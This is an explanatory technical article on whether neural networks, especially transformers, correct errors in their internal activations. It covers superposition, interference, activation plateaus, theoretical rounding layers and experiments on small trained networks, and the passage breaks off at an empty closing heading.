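# Error correction in the internal activations of neural networks

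## Activations, perturbations and what counts as correcting an error

A neural network processes an input through a series of layers, each of which computes a list of numbers from the previous layer's list. Error correction means that later layers reduce a disturbance in those numbers while keeping the information the network later uses. Engineers deliberately build error correction into computer memory and radio links but not into language models, so if language models have it, training must have produced it. The evidence is easy to misread because a network's output can stay the same after a disturbance for reasons unrelated to correction.

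### Layers and the residual stream

Most of the evidence comes from transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each one, the residual stream. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, this vector has 4,096 entries. Each layer computes a contribution from the vector and adds it on. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, write the step from one layer to the next as

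xᵢ₊₁ = xᵢ + cᵢ, where cᵢ = Attnᵢ(xᵢ) + MLPᵢ(xᵢ + Attnᵢ(xᵢ)).

The attention block (Attn) brings in information from earlier tokens. The MLP block, a small feed-forward network, works on each token separately. In most current models a normalisation step rescales the input to each block. After the last layer the model converts the vector into logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary, and then into probabilities for the next token.

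An activation is the vector a network computes at one layer, for one token in a language model. A perturbation is any change to an activation, deliberate or accidental, with a direction and a size. Because layers add to the residual stream rather than overwriting it, a perturbation stays there by default. A layer can remove it only by adding a vector in the opposite direction.

### Features, superposition and interference

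A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the language of the text. Researchers usually assume that each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) sets out this view, in which an activation is a sum x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …, where W₁ is the direction of the first feature and x₁ is how strongly that feature is present. The dot product of the activation with W₁ gives a reading of x₁.

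A space with n dimensions has at most n mutually perpendicular directions. A network that represents more than n features in that space has to use directions that are only nearly perpendicular. This is called superposition, and it causes interference, in which an active feature produces a small false reading on every feature whose direction overlaps with its own.

The directions A = (1, 0) and B = (0.2, 0.98) both have length 1, and their dot product is 0.2. If the input contains feature A at strength 1 and B is absent, the activation is (1, 0). The reading for A is correctly 1, but the reading for B is 0.2 when it should be 0. Two directions in a plane can be at right angles, which would avoid this error, but five cannot all be perpendicular to one another. When Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to store five equally important, rarely active features in two dimensions, the learned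 directions pointed to the corners of a regular pentagon, where neighbouring directions have a dot product of about 0.31.

A nonlinear step can remove this error. Suppose a ReLU neuron in the next layer has a bias of -0.25, so it subtracts 0.25 from the reading for B and sets any negative result to zero. The false 0.2 becomes 0, while a genuine 1 becomes 0.75, which a larger weight can scale back to 1. However, this step also erases a genuine but faint B at strength 0.2, and it fails if five active features each overlap with B by 0.2, because their false readings add up to 1 and pass the threshold. Superposition therefore works best when few features are active at once.

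Some theorists propose computation in superposition, in which a layer computes more nonlinear functions of features than it has neurons. Interference then enters the computation and passes to the next layer, and under some conditions the network has to remove it to keep working.

The true features of a language model are unknown. A common way to estimate them is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, plus a leftover error. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) uses an SAE for Google's Gemma-2-9B with about 16,000 directions. This is several times the number of dimensions, so the directions cannot all be orthogonal, although Patrawala and colleagues describe SAE directions that way. The directions are candidate features and may miss the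 real ones.

### Interventions

Researchers disturb activations in a few standard ways. In activation patching, they replace an activation with one from another run, or with an edited copy, and then run the remaining layers. Ablation removes a component's contribution, for instance by setting it to zero or to its average.

Steering adds a fixed vector to activations to change the model's behaviour. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, averaged Llama's layer 16 activations separately over English and Chinese Wikipedia text, then added the difference between the averages to activations from English documents. The model often continued in Chinese. A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that researchers train to read a property off an activation without changing it.

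### Where errors come from

Interference arises inside the network on every input. It is the hardest error to study because the network never computes an interference-free activation to compare with the actual one. This is one reason much of the work on interference uses toy networks whose features the researchers chose themselves.

Errors that an experimenter introduces are easier to measure, because running the same input without the intervention gives the clean activation. These errors include added noise, steering vectors and the removal of components. Ablating a component to zero is the same as adding a perturbation equal to minus its whole contribution, which is often large and far from random.

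Rounding in arithmetic also perturbs activations. Many models run in 16-bit precision, and Zhu, Thai and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Numerical Instability in LLM Inference*, traced most of the resulting error to the points where one GPU program rounds its 32-bit result to 16 bits before passing it to the next. Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, changed the input vectors of two language models in tiny steps. Most steps left the final activation bit-for-bit identical, but rare ones made it jump. Rounding alone makes the output flat here, but these steps are far too small to matter for the rest of the subject.

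Hardware faults can flip a bit during a computation. Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, injected one such fault per run. On a set of science questions, Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini scored between 81.3% and 82.2% when the fault hit any of the first 29 of its 32 layers, and about 80.3% when it hit one of the last three. They attribute the difference to self-correction by the layers after the fault. This may be right, but they measured only accuracy, and a fault that stayed in the residual stream without affecting the answer would give the same scores.

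Finally, the input may be damaged. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, deleted, replaced or misspelled words in prompts for five language models. The models still answered many of the prompts correctly. Garg and Beck warn that getting the same answer does not show that the model still performed the original computation, and that a pretrained model may use stored knowledge to fill in information lost from the prompt.

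Garg and Beck also examined the internal activations of several models, including a 10-layer transformer trained only on undamaged number sequences. At its first layer, patching in a clean activation at a damaged position changed the correct answer's score about 20 times as much as patching at an intact position. By the fourth or fifth layer, patching at intact positions had the larger effect. These results show where the damage has its effect at each layer, but not how much of the damage any layer removed.

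### Tolerance and correction

Tolerance means that a perturbation has little effect on later activations or on the output, whatever the reason. Error correction is narrower because it requires later computation to reduce the perturbation while keeping the information the network uses. Successful correction produces tolerance, but so do at least three other mechanisms.

The weights of later layers may have almost no component along the perturbation's direction. The perturbation then reaches the end of the residual stream at full size and has almost no effect on those layers.

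Normalisation may shrink the change. For the common variant RMSNorm, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, give the Jacobian, the matrix that says how small changes in a layer's input change its output:

J = (√D / ‖x‖) · (I − xxᵀ / ‖x‖²),

where D is the number of dimensions and ‖x‖ the length of the activation. The second factor deletes whatever part of the perturbation lies along x itself. The first shrinks the rest in proportion as x gets longer, and x does tend to get longer with depth, because, as *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) explains, layers' outputs often point partly along the stream they add to. A perturbation of length 5 at right angles to a stream of length 50 turns it by 5.7 degrees. Once the stream has grown to 200, the same perturbation turns it by 1.4 degrees, although no layer has removed any of it. The weights after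 each normalisation can also enlarge what normalisation shrank, and *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) leaves it as an empirical question which effect wins in a trained network.

An output can tolerate an error that the network hasn't corrected, because the output may saturate. If the best token leads the runner-up by 8 logits, it has a probability of 99.97% (counting only those two), and a perturbation that cuts the lead to 6 still leaves it at 99.75%. Zhu and colleagues provide a real example of tolerance, with nothing to suggest correction. They compared 16-bit runs with a 32-bit reference, layer by layer, and in Qwen3-14B the squared error grew exponentially with depth, though some of that growth may only reflect the residual stream's vectors getting longer. Answers to medical exam questions still held steady until the final error crossed a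 threshold, after which they flipped much more often.

In true correction, later layers write a contribution that opposes the perturbation and moves the activation back towards its clean value.

### Telling them apart

Tracking the difference between the perturbed and clean activations from layer to layer largely distinguishes these cases, which the output alone cannot do. If the perturbation does not affect what later layers compute, the difference keeps its length and direction. If normalisation is responsible, the difference keeps its length but becomes a smaller share of the residual stream. Under saturation, the difference may even grow, and the logits may change without changing the chosen token. The difference gets shorter only when layers cancel the perturbation.

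Whether a perturbation appears to have been corrected can depend on the measure used. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025), a study of whether language models can notice vectors injected into them, tracked three quantities after an injection: the cosine similarity between the perturbed and clean streams, the ratio of their lengths, and the projection of their difference onto the injected vector. It reports that the cosine similarity climbed back towards 1 and the projection decayed exponentially, and interprets this as active attenuation. The cosine similarity is weak evidence, since it also rises if both runs add the same large contributions to the stream. The projection is better evidence because it falls only if something cancels the injected vector along its own direction. But the difference may have rotated into other directions, so its full length should be measured too.

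Jaca and colleagues made a tiny random change to the input vectors of a 1.5-billion-parameter model and tracked the size of the whole difference it caused in the activations. The difference grew quickly in the first layers, levelled off through the middle and shrank in the last ones. Error correction would make the difference shrink, but Jaca and colleagues interpret the late decrease as the network settling on a next token. The two explanations can't be distinguished by the size of the difference alone.

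The Jacobian provides a more local test. Patrawala and colleagues consider a small perturbation Δ to which a layer responds by adding λΔ, so that (1 + λ)Δ remains in the stream. If λ is near 0, the layer leaves the perturbation almost unchanged. If λ is positive, the layer amplifies it, and if λ is −1, the layer removes it completely.

Removing a perturbation counts as error correction only if useful information survives. A layer that cancelled every difference between activations would remove all perturbations, but it would also erase all content. One test is to take two clean activations that differ in a known feature and check that their difference persists while a random difference of equal size fades. Another is to train probes for the feature before and after the layers in question. If the network stays more sensitive to feature directions than to other directions, the correction is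 feature-specific.

Sometimes no clean activation exists. Finlayson and colleagues fed models synthetic activations that matched only the statistics of real ones, and found that over successive layers their lengths came to grow at nearly the same rate as those of real activations. They infer that the layers move unusual activations toward typical ones. The inference is reasonable, but a typical activation can still be wrong. When the researchers steered a single token of Llama's reply to "Why is the sky blue?", the later activations settled into the pattern typical of refusals, and the model coherently refused to answer a harmless question.

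### Three phenomena

An activation plateau is a range around a real activation in which perturbations barely change later activations or the output. Self-repair is the tendency of later components to partly make up for a component that an experimenter has removed. In adjacent-layer correction, a layer partly reverses the previous layer's contribution during a forward pass with no intervention.

A stable region is a part of activation space where all points give nearly the same output, surrounded by a zone where the output changes rapidly. The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest rotation of an activation towards a given direction that makes the downstream change exceed a set threshold.

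Evidence for one of the three phenomena is not necessarily evidence for another. Plateau experiments make small changes to an intact network, while self-repair experiments remove part of it. Adjacent-layer correction involves no introduced error, and what the next layer reverses may have been useful for one step. A plateau also doesn't prove that any correction is happening. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, who measure plateaus, allow that they might reflect a learned robustness unrelated to correction. A model can also show one phenomenon without another. Patrawala and colleagues found adjacent-layer correction in five of seven model families but not in GPT-2. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim note that earlier work had already found activation plateaus in GPT-2.

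## Why networks that pack many features together should need error correction

### Reliable computation from unreliable parts

In 1956 the mathematician John von Neumann asked whether a machine can compute reliably when its parts sometimes fail. His solution was to use three copies of each gate and have later gates take the majority of their outputs. If each copy independently fails 1% of the time, the majority is wrong only about 0.03% of the time. The gates that take the majority can fail too, but von Neumann showed that nesting the scheme inside itself still makes the final error as small as desired, as long as each gate fails less often than a certain threshold.

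Zlokapa, Tan and colleagues (2022) extended this result to neural networks in *Fault-Tolerant Neural Networks from Biological Error Correction Codes*. They distinguish error correction, in which perfect gates repair a damaged signal, from fault tolerance, in which every gate is faulty, including those that do the repair. For ReLU neurons that sometimes wrongly output zero, they replaced the majority vote with the median of three copies and found a threshold of about 3.7%.

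Continuous noise is harder to remove. Averaging N noisy copies of a neuron divides the noise by √N, so halving the noise takes four times as many neurons. Zlokapa and colleagues instead restricted each neuron to a discrete set of values and stored the value in a code modelled on the grid cells that track an animal's position. Their network decodes each noisy signal to the nearest permitted value, which removes small errors before they can accumulate, and then encodes the value again. With 3,000 copies of each part of the code, they estimate thresholds of about 1.4 for the standard deviation of the noise and about 70% for the failure rate of connections.

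If a language model stores its features in superposition, a correcting layer has to read its input and write its output along overlapping directions, so it adds some interference of its own. This makes the problem partly one of fault tolerance, although the model's nearly exact arithmetic makes it look more like error correction.

### Many computations in one layer

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) makes the main theoretical case for error correction. It models each feature as a bit, 1 if present and 0 if absent. A layer with d neurons represents m > d features, at most s of which are present at once.

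They call the features ε-linearly represented if there is a fixed read-off vector rₖ for each feature k such that

|rₖ · a(x) − fₖ(x)| < ε

for every feature and every input x, where a(x) is the activation and fₖ(x) the true bit. With ε = 0.1, an absent feature always reads between −0.1 and 0.1 and a present one between 0.9 and 1.1. This is stricter than the usual test for a linear probe, which only needs some threshold that separates the two cases. Such a threshold can exist even when the gap between present and absent is tiny, and then a tiny error is enough to give the wrong answer.

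Once m exceeds d, no choice of read-off vectors brings the error to zero. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, prove a version of a standard bound. If every feature reads itself at strength 1, the mean squared false reading that one feature causes on another is at least

(m − d) / (d(m − 1)),

which approaches 1/d when m is much larger than d. At d = 10,000 a typical false reading is then about 0.01. If s features are present and their false readings have random signs, the total is about √(s/d), or 0.02 for s = 4. Random directions already come within 0.05% of the bound. In the 40 released decoder matrices that Borobia and colleagues examined, 24 of them from sparse autoencoders, the mean squared false reading was between 0.6% and 20% above the bound, so estimates that assume random directions are slightly optimistic.

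This floor applies only to linear readings. Applying a threshold can still correctly show whether each feature is present, and every form of correction in this section depends on this.

Hänni and colleagues study a network that must compute the logical AND of every pair of features. The direct method uses one neuron per pair, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), which outputs 1 only if both features are 1. For 1,000 features this takes about 500,000 neurons.

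Their alternative gives each neuron a random subset of the features, with weight 1 for each and a bias of −1, so the neuron fires when at least two of them are present. To read "A and B", the network averages all the neurons whose subsets contain both A and B. Suppose there are 20 such neurons, and one subset also contains C. If A and B are present, all 20 neurons output 1 and the average is 1. If A and C are present but B is absent, only the neuron with C in its subset fires, and the average is 0.05 instead of 0. The error stays small as long as few features are present, because few of the subsets that contain A and B also contain any given third feature.

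When the inputs are not in superposition, the number of neurons this needs grows only as a power of log m. When they are in superposition, the required width is about m^(2/3) according to the abstract and about √m according to the theorem in the body. Both are far below the m²/2 neurons that the direct method needs. Hänni and colleagues also prove that a wide enough layer with random weights makes all the ANDs readable.

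A single layer of threshold units can cope with interference without separate correction, because the thresholds discard it. In *The Ball and the Box*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) calculated how many dimensions a stored activation needs for one such layer to read every pairwise AND from it. For a million features with 20 present at once, their formulas give between 3,200 and 5,400 dimensions, depending on how the thresholds are set and on whether the expected number of wrong outputs must go to zero or only the probability of any wrong output. However, this scheme gives every AND its own output unit, which here means 500 billion units. The difficulty begins when a network must also store its results in superposition and continue computing with them.

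### How errors grow with depth

The output of the AND layer is slightly wrong, and the next layer takes it as input. For the version with random weights, Hänni and colleagues prove a bound on the outgoing error that includes √s times the incoming error. With s = 4, the error could double at every layer. An error of 0.02 could grow to 0.32 after four layers and 0.64 after five, enough to make an absent feature look present. Hänni and colleagues call the growth only potentially exponential because this is an upper bound and errors may partly cancel in practice, but they can't rule out exponential growth for a plain stack of AND layers.

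They therefore place a correcting layer between computing layers. By their Lemma 7, if m is at most about d^1.5 and the readings are off by no more than about 1/√d, a single MLP layer can output the same bits with a much smaller error. Throughout, "about" means up to powers of log d.

Theorem 8 applies this to whole Boolean circuits, which are layers of gates such as AND and OR acting on bits. A network of width about m^(2/3)s² and depth 2L can emulate a circuit with L layers of m gates each. This holds for all but a negligible fraction of the inputs for which at most s bits are on at every stage. The depth doubles because every computing layer is paired with a correcting layer. For a circuit with a million gates per layer, m^(2/3) is 10,000. With s = 4, the factor s² raises the width to 160,000 before any logarithmic factors, which is still less than a million.

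### The rounding layer

The correcting layer in Theorem 21 of Hänni and colleagues first reads every feature from the noisy activation. It writes each reading to a small random set of about √(d/s) neurons, with a random plus or minus sign at each neuron, and then rounds every neuron to the nearest whole number. A later layer recovers a feature by undoing the signs and averaging over that feature's neurons.

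With d = 10,000 and s = 4, each feature has 50 neurons. If there are 20,000 features, each neuron receives readings from about 100 of them. Nearly all of these features are absent on any given input, so the neuron should usually be exactly 0, but it receives the sum of about 100 small false readings.

The random signs keep this sum small. A hundred false readings of 0.02 would add up to 2 if they all had the same sign, but with random signs they typically add up to about 0.2. Writing each feature to only a small set of neurons also keeps the sum small. If the layer wrote every feature to every neuron, each neuron would collect 20,000 false readings, which would typically add up to about 2.8 even with random signs.

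For values between 0 and 1, the layer rounds with the function

r(x) = 3(ReLU(x − 1/3) − ReLU(x − 2/3)).

For x = 0.2 both ReLUs output 0, so r(0.2) = 0 and the error disappears. For x = 0.9 the ReLUs output 0.567 and 0.233, the difference is 1/3, and r(0.9) = 1. For x = 0.5 only the first ReLU is active, with output 1/6, so r(0.5) = 0.5. The function is flat below 1/3 and above 2/3. Between them it has a slope of 3, so errors there triple, and 0.55 becomes 0.65. Shifted copies of r make a staircase from −2 to 2, which takes eight ReLUs for each rounded neuron.

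Error correction can fail in two ways. Interference causes a failure if the false readings in a neuron add up to more than 1/3, because the neuron then leaves the flat part of the staircase and rounding no longer restores the right value. The other failure is a collision, in which two features that are both present share a neuron. The neuron should then be 2 if their signs agree and 0 if they differ. The staircase preserves both values, but it cuts off the sum when three or more features with the same sign share a neuron, which is very rare when few features are present.

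Shared neurons also limit how accurate the output can be. An absent feature with 50 neurons shares, on average, one of them with the four features that are present. That neuron contributes 1 or −1 to the average, which changes the reading by 0.02. This equals √(s/d), the error that a fresh set of random directions would have. The correcting layer can therefore undo the growth of errors in earlier layers, but it can't remove the interference that comes with superposition. Writing each feature to fewer neurons would reduce the noise in each neuron, but each shared neuron would distort the reading more.

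### How wide the network must be

A rough estimate shows when rounding works. A neuron receives readings from about m/√(sd) features, and each reading is off by about √(s/d) at best. With random signs, the noise per neuron is therefore about

√(m/√(sd)) × √(s/d).

This has to be well below 1/3. For a fixed s, it stays below a given level as long as m grows no faster than d^1.5, which gives the exponent 2/3 in Theorem 8.

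The table gives the formula's results for three networks with s = 4, assuming that the noise is normally distributed and that the incoming readings have only the unavoidable error √(s/d).

| Neurons (d) | Features (m) | Noise per neuron | Neurons off by more than 1/3 | Error of a reading before the layer | Error of a reading after the layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 20,000 | 0.2 | 10% | 0.02 | 0.025 |
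| 10,000 | 100,000 | 0.45 | 46% | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| 1,000,000 | 5,000,000 | 0.1 | 0.09% | 0.002 | 0.002 |

With 10,000 neurons and 20,000 features, the layer makes the readings slightly worse. Rounding halves the noise in each neuron, but the shared neurons add more error than this removes. With 100,000 features, almost half of the neurons fall outside the flat part of the staircase, so rounding does nothing useful and the error more than triples. Only the network with a million neurons holds the error at its minimum, and even there the margin is small. By the same estimate, the layer reduces an incoming error of 0.003 to about 0.0025, but increases an error of 0.004 to about 0.005.

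The proof requires the stronger condition that every neuron is within 1/3 of its correct value. With four features present, this condition allows more features than neurons only in layers wider than roughly 130,000 neurons, about 30 times the width of Llama 3.1 8B's residual stream.

The guarantee is asymptotic. It shows that correction can keep up with superposition as networks grow without limit, but not that a model of today's size can use this mechanism. Hänni and colleagues chose the mechanism because they could prove things about it, so a different one might do better at practical widths. Still, the numbers show that the room for correction can be narrow and closes quickly as the number of features grows.

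### From logic gates to whole circuits

Later work extended the argument from logic gates to small neural networks, or circuits, that share one large network. Suppose T circuits, each with n neurons per layer, sit inside a network with N neurons per layer. N is less than Tn, so the circuits have to share neurons, and only z circuits are active on a given input. Each neuron in a circuit is spread over several neurons in the large network, and any two circuits overlap as little as possible.

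The first version of this mathematics was wrong about how errors build up over several layers, and in its construction they grow too fast. The main conclusion still holds in the corrected version: the number of weights in the large network, rather than the number of neurons, limits the number of circuits. The corrected version also changes how the circuits share neurons and explains more clearly where the errors come from.

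In the first layer, an active circuit leaks a little of its signal into inactive circuits that share its neurons. This does little harm at first, because nobody needs the output of an inactive circuit. But the weights of the inactive circuits are still in the network, so in the second layer they process the leaked signal and pass some of it back into the active circuits as noise. There are many more inactive circuits than active ones, so these small amounts of noise add up.

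Ignoring constant factors, the error in an active circuit is √((z − 1)n/N) in the first layer and

√((l − 1)zTn²/N²)

in layer l from the second layer onwards. Take 557 circuits with four neurons per layer in a network with 1,000 neurons per layer. If only one circuit is active, its error is zero in the first layer, about 0.09 in the second and 0.13 in the third.

The largest errors thus appear only from the second layer onward, so a network with a single computing layer has no need to correct them. Many toy networks used in experiments have just one such layer, and finding no sign of error correction in them is little evidence about deeper networks. Adding noise to the input is a simple way to imitate the conditions in a later layer.

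The error grows this slowly only because the construction suppresses noise. Without suppression, the error would be multiplied by about √(Tn/N) at each layer, or 1.5 in the example. The construction suppresses noise using the flat part of the ReLU. A neuron that only inactive circuits use stays at zero as long as the noise is small, so noise can pass only through the few neurons that active circuits switch on.

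A hand-built network with the dimensions of the example put this to the test. Each circuit rotates a two-dimensional vector by its own fixed angle at every layer, provided that an on-off signal α is 1. To keep α clean, each layer computes

ReLU(2α − 0.5) − ReLU(2α − 1.5),

which gives exactly 0 for any α below 0.25 and exactly 1 for any α above 0.75. A single ReLU(2α − 1) would also map 0 to 0 and 1 to 1, but it would double any error near 1 at every layer.

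The network worked for only a few rotations. With one active circuit, the average circuit did better than guessing the mean for four of the five rotations, and every circuit did so for the first two. With two active circuits, the first rotation was the only one where every circuit beat that guess. With three, at least one circuit did not beat it even on the first rotation. The errors also grew faster than the theory predicts. Once the noise was large enough to switch on neurons that should have stayed off, those neurons let through more noise, which switched on further neurons. Together, the circuits had only 2.2 times as many neurons as the large network.

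This failure resembles the thresholds described by von Neumann and by Zlokapa and colleagues. Correction keeps the computation stable until the noise passes a certain level, after which errors compound. A real network that corrects errors in this way should therefore tolerate small disturbances but fail abruptly once they exceed that level.

### What the argument assumes

All of this suggests that if a network computes with many sparse features in superposition over several layers, it needs some way to limit interference. Real networks may not compute this way.

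In the model of Hänni and colleagues, features are sparse and binary, meaning each is either present or absent. Rounding suits binary features, but it would erase differences in the strength of a graded feature, since 0.1 and 0.3 would both become 0. Sparsity matters because collisions become common when many features are present at once. Hänni and colleagues accept that some features of real networks may be neither binary nor sparse, and add that their whole way of looking at computation "could turn out to be thoroughly confused".

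Their networks also have no residual stream, so a correcting layer can replace the noisy activation with a clean one, whereas a transformer block would have to compute the error and subtract it. The circuit constructions can be adapted to residual networks, but they need a different embedding to contain the noise.

A real network may also have fewer independent computations than the theory allows. "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The capital of France is" both lead to "Paris", so a model can use many of the same neurons for both without having to separate them. Some computations are also shallow, so errors have fewer layers in which to build up. A model that exploits such structure has less interference to correct.

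Hänni and colleagues proved that suitable weights exist by choosing them by hand or drawing them at random. The most important gap is that these constructions don't guarantee that gradient training finds such weights, as the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out. Trained networks may also compute in a quite different way. The small networks in *Compressed Computation* (2025), trained to compute all pairwise ANDs, spread each computation as widely as possible across neurons instead of using a small set of neurons for each.

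Evidence of error correction has to come from disturbing the activations and observing what later layers do. Finding the right quantities in the activations is not enough. A random layer already makes all pairwise ANDs readable, so a probe can find an AND that no later layer uses.

### Two predictions

The theory makes two predictions about such experiments. The first is a threshold-like response. Hänni and colleagues expect a network that corrects errors to undo small changes to an activation, so the output responds nonlinearly as the change grows. For example, suppose an experimenter gradually adds the direction of an absent feature to the input of the rounding layer. Up to a strength of about 1/3, the feature's neurons stay at 0 and the change is removed. Between 1/3 and 2/3, the output rises three times as fast as the input. Beyond 2/3, the feature is fully on, and adding a little more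 has no further effect. Noise from other features makes the transitions between these ranges more gradual but preserves the overall pattern.

In a language model, this would appear as an activation plateau with a sharp edge. Hänni and colleagues cite the plateaus found earlier in GPT-2 as weak evidence for error correction. The evidence is weak because a plateau can have other causes.

The second prediction, as Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim argue, is that a mechanism that removes interference has to treat feature directions differently from other directions. In the rounding layer with a million neurons and five million features, a step of length 1 along a feature direction moves that feature's 500 neurons by 1 each and switches the feature on. A step of the same length in a random direction changes every feature's reading by about 0.001. Each neuron receives about 2,500 of these readings,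 which add up to roughly 0.05, and rounding removes almost all of it. Mixtures of features fall in between. If the step is divided equally among ten features, each reading rises by 0.32, just under 1/3, and without other noise, rounding removes the whole step.

The plateau should therefore end sooner along feature directions than along random directions or mixtures of many features. A network without superposition could also be more sensitive to the directions it uses, because its weights filter out the rest. This explanation fails when there are more features than dimensions. For very small steps, the squared size of the response is a quadratic function of the direction, and Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim point out that a quadratic function in d dimensions can't favour many more than d directions over all others. If a network is more sensitive to that many directions than to the rest,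 the cause must be nonlinear, and they have since looked for such an effect in language models.

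## Whether small trained networks learn to remove noise

Small networks trained on artificial tasks are the easiest place to check whether gradient training finds error-correcting weights, because researchers choose the features and know the correct output for every input.

### A network trained to denoise

The most direct test is to train a network to do what the hand-built rounding layer does. In an experiment from January 2026, the input is a long list of numbers, one for each feature. Two or three are 1 and the rest are 0, with a little Gaussian noise added to every number. The target is the same list without the noise. Rounding each number to the nearest integer would solve the task, but the network can't give each number its own neuron, because its single hidden layer is narrower than the input. In the main run, the hidden layer has 1,024 neurons for 3,072 features, so it has to represent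 them in superposition.

The neurons have no biases and use the function tanh(x)³ instead of a ReLU. This function is almost flat around zero and levels off near 1 and −1 for large inputs. An input of 0.2 gives about 0.008, while an input of 1.5 gives 0.74. Small disturbances therefore nearly vanish, much as they do on the flat steps of the rounding layer. The choice of function accounts for part of the noise removal, but training still has to find weights that keep the noise in the flat part around zero and the signal outside it.

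The usual loss, mean squared error, would mostly push the network towards outputting zero, which is useless for further computation. With two features present, a network that always outputs zero has a total squared error of 2. If a network instead reads every feature linearly from random directions in the 1,024 dimensions, the two present features cause a false reading of about 0.044 on each of the 3,070 absent ones, and the squares of these readings add up to about 6. Such a network does best by shrinking all its outputs to a quarter of their proper size, which brings the error down to 1.5. The experiment therefore uses a rebalanced loss that removes the advantage of outputting zero.

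For comparison, a second network has the same number of weights but more neurons than features, so it doesn't need superposition. Its trained weights take only five distinct values, apart from small numerical errors, and each neuron handles at most one feature. In the network with superposition, the input weights form three groups, scattered around 0, 1.5 and −1.5, and the pattern of connections between features and neurons looks random.

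Physicists call the cause of this disorder frustration, meaning that a system can't meet all its local requirements at once. One example is three magnets at the corners of a triangle, each pointing up or down, where each pair has the lowest energy when its magnets point in opposite directions. If the first points up and the second down, the third has to match one of them. Six of the eight possible arrangements tie for the lowest total energy, but none has every pair pointing in opposite directions. A large triangular grid has a vast number of equally good arrangements, and most of them look disordered.

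The denoising network has three times as many features as neurons, so some features must share neurons, although the loss would be lowest if none did. Training settles into one of a huge number of sharing patterns that are about equally good. Some features then overlap more than others, and the individual weights shift slightly to compensate, which produces the scatter within each group.

This result fits the theory well, since the rounding layer also connects each feature to a small random set of neurons. A random connection pattern explained the trained weights well, although the two outer groups of weights had some extra structure that a simplified theory did not predict. However, the loss directly rewarded noise removal, so the experiment shows that gradient training can find a correcting layer but does not show that it will when the network is trained on another task. The noise was also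 independent for each feature, whereas interference depends on which other features are present.

### The compressed-computation dispute

A network trained for another task might learn to remove interference as a by-product, but only if it computes in superposition. For some time it was unclear whether any trained network computed this way.

In 2025 Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues presented a small network that seemed to have learned to remove noise. It has 50 ReLU neurons and has to output xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ) for each of 100 input features between −1 and 1, most of which are zero at any time. A residual connection carries the xᵢ term straight to the output, so the neurons only have to supply the ReLU terms. If each neuron handles one feature, the network can compute 50 of these terms exactly. Ignoring a feature gives an average squared error of 1/6 whenever that feature is active, so ignoring half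 of them gives an error of 0.083 per feature, averaged over all 100. The trained network reached about 0.06 and treated all 100 features alike, as if it had found a way to compute them all.

*Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (Bhagat, Molas-Medina et al., 2025) gives a different explanation. The network represents its inputs as 100 random directions in a 1,000-dimensional residual stream and reads them out along the same directions. Because the directions overlap slightly, the residual connection passes on each input with small amounts of the others mixed in. To make the total output correct, the neurons have to produce ReLU(x) + Mx, where M is a fixed matrix that offsets this leakage, which means they are in effect learning from noisy labels.

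The network's advantage grew with the size of M, up to a point, and disappeared when Bhagat and colleagues removed M from the task. When they trained a network with M and then continued training without it, the loss immediately rose to the level of the simple solution or above. M probably helps because the leakage already supplies part of the required output in some directions, so the 50 neurons can work on the others. The directions the neurons had learned did lie mostly in the space of M's top 50 eigenvalues.

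The network therefore removes noise only in a weak sense. Its neurons offset some of the leakage, but only because the target includes that offset. They do this with something close to a fixed linear map, and the network has nothing like a threshold that separates signal from interference.

### A loss that punishes large errors

In *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the residual connection from this network, which eliminates M and leaves ReLU(x) as the whole target. They also replaced the squared error with the fourth power of the error, the L⁴ loss, which favours many small errors over a few large ones. A single error of 1 gives a loss of 1 under both, but ten errors of 0.3 give 0.9 under squared error and only 0.08 under L⁴.

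With squared error, the network still computed 50 features and ignored the other 50. With L⁴ loss, it computed all 100 about equally well, and the solution that ignores half of them had a loss about 28 times as high. Exponents of 2.5, 3, 6 and 8 also spread the error evenly over all the features, so the effect is not specific to an exponent of 4.

In the trained network, each feature has a codeword, a set of five to seven neurons that respond to it. Each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords. A feature's input weights are about 0.34 for the neurons in its codeword and about −0.02 for all others, and the output layer reads the feature from roughly the same neurons. To test this account, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim placed the activations produced by one feature on the neurons of another feature's codeword. The network then output the second feature every time.

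The exact choice of codewords matters little. Hand-designed codes with small overlaps between codewords gave a loss only 1.12 times that of the trained network. Purely random codes of the same length gave 1.9 times the loss. Training doesn't always produce sparse codewords, though, as the pairwise-AND networks in *Compressed Computation* show.

Borobia and colleagues trained 400 networks of this kind and also found that the loss function made the largest difference. They calculated how many features can be present at once while a linear rule with a threshold is still guaranteed to detect every feature. With 50 neurons and 100 features, the average limit was four for networks trained under L⁴ and three for untrained networks with random weights. With 400 neurons and 800 features, the averages were ten and eight. For networks trained under squared error, the limit never rose above one. Training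 under L⁴ therefore improves on random weights, but random weights already provide most of the benefit.

The L⁴ network limits interference by shrinking its outputs, so an input of 1 produces about 0.81. This shrinks the false readings on absent features and the true reading by the same factor. The ratio between them stays the same, so the network isn't removing noise. It also has no later layer that interference could disrupt. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim leave open whether a deeper network would develop anything like the correcting layers of Hänni and colleagues.

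### A trained Bloom filter

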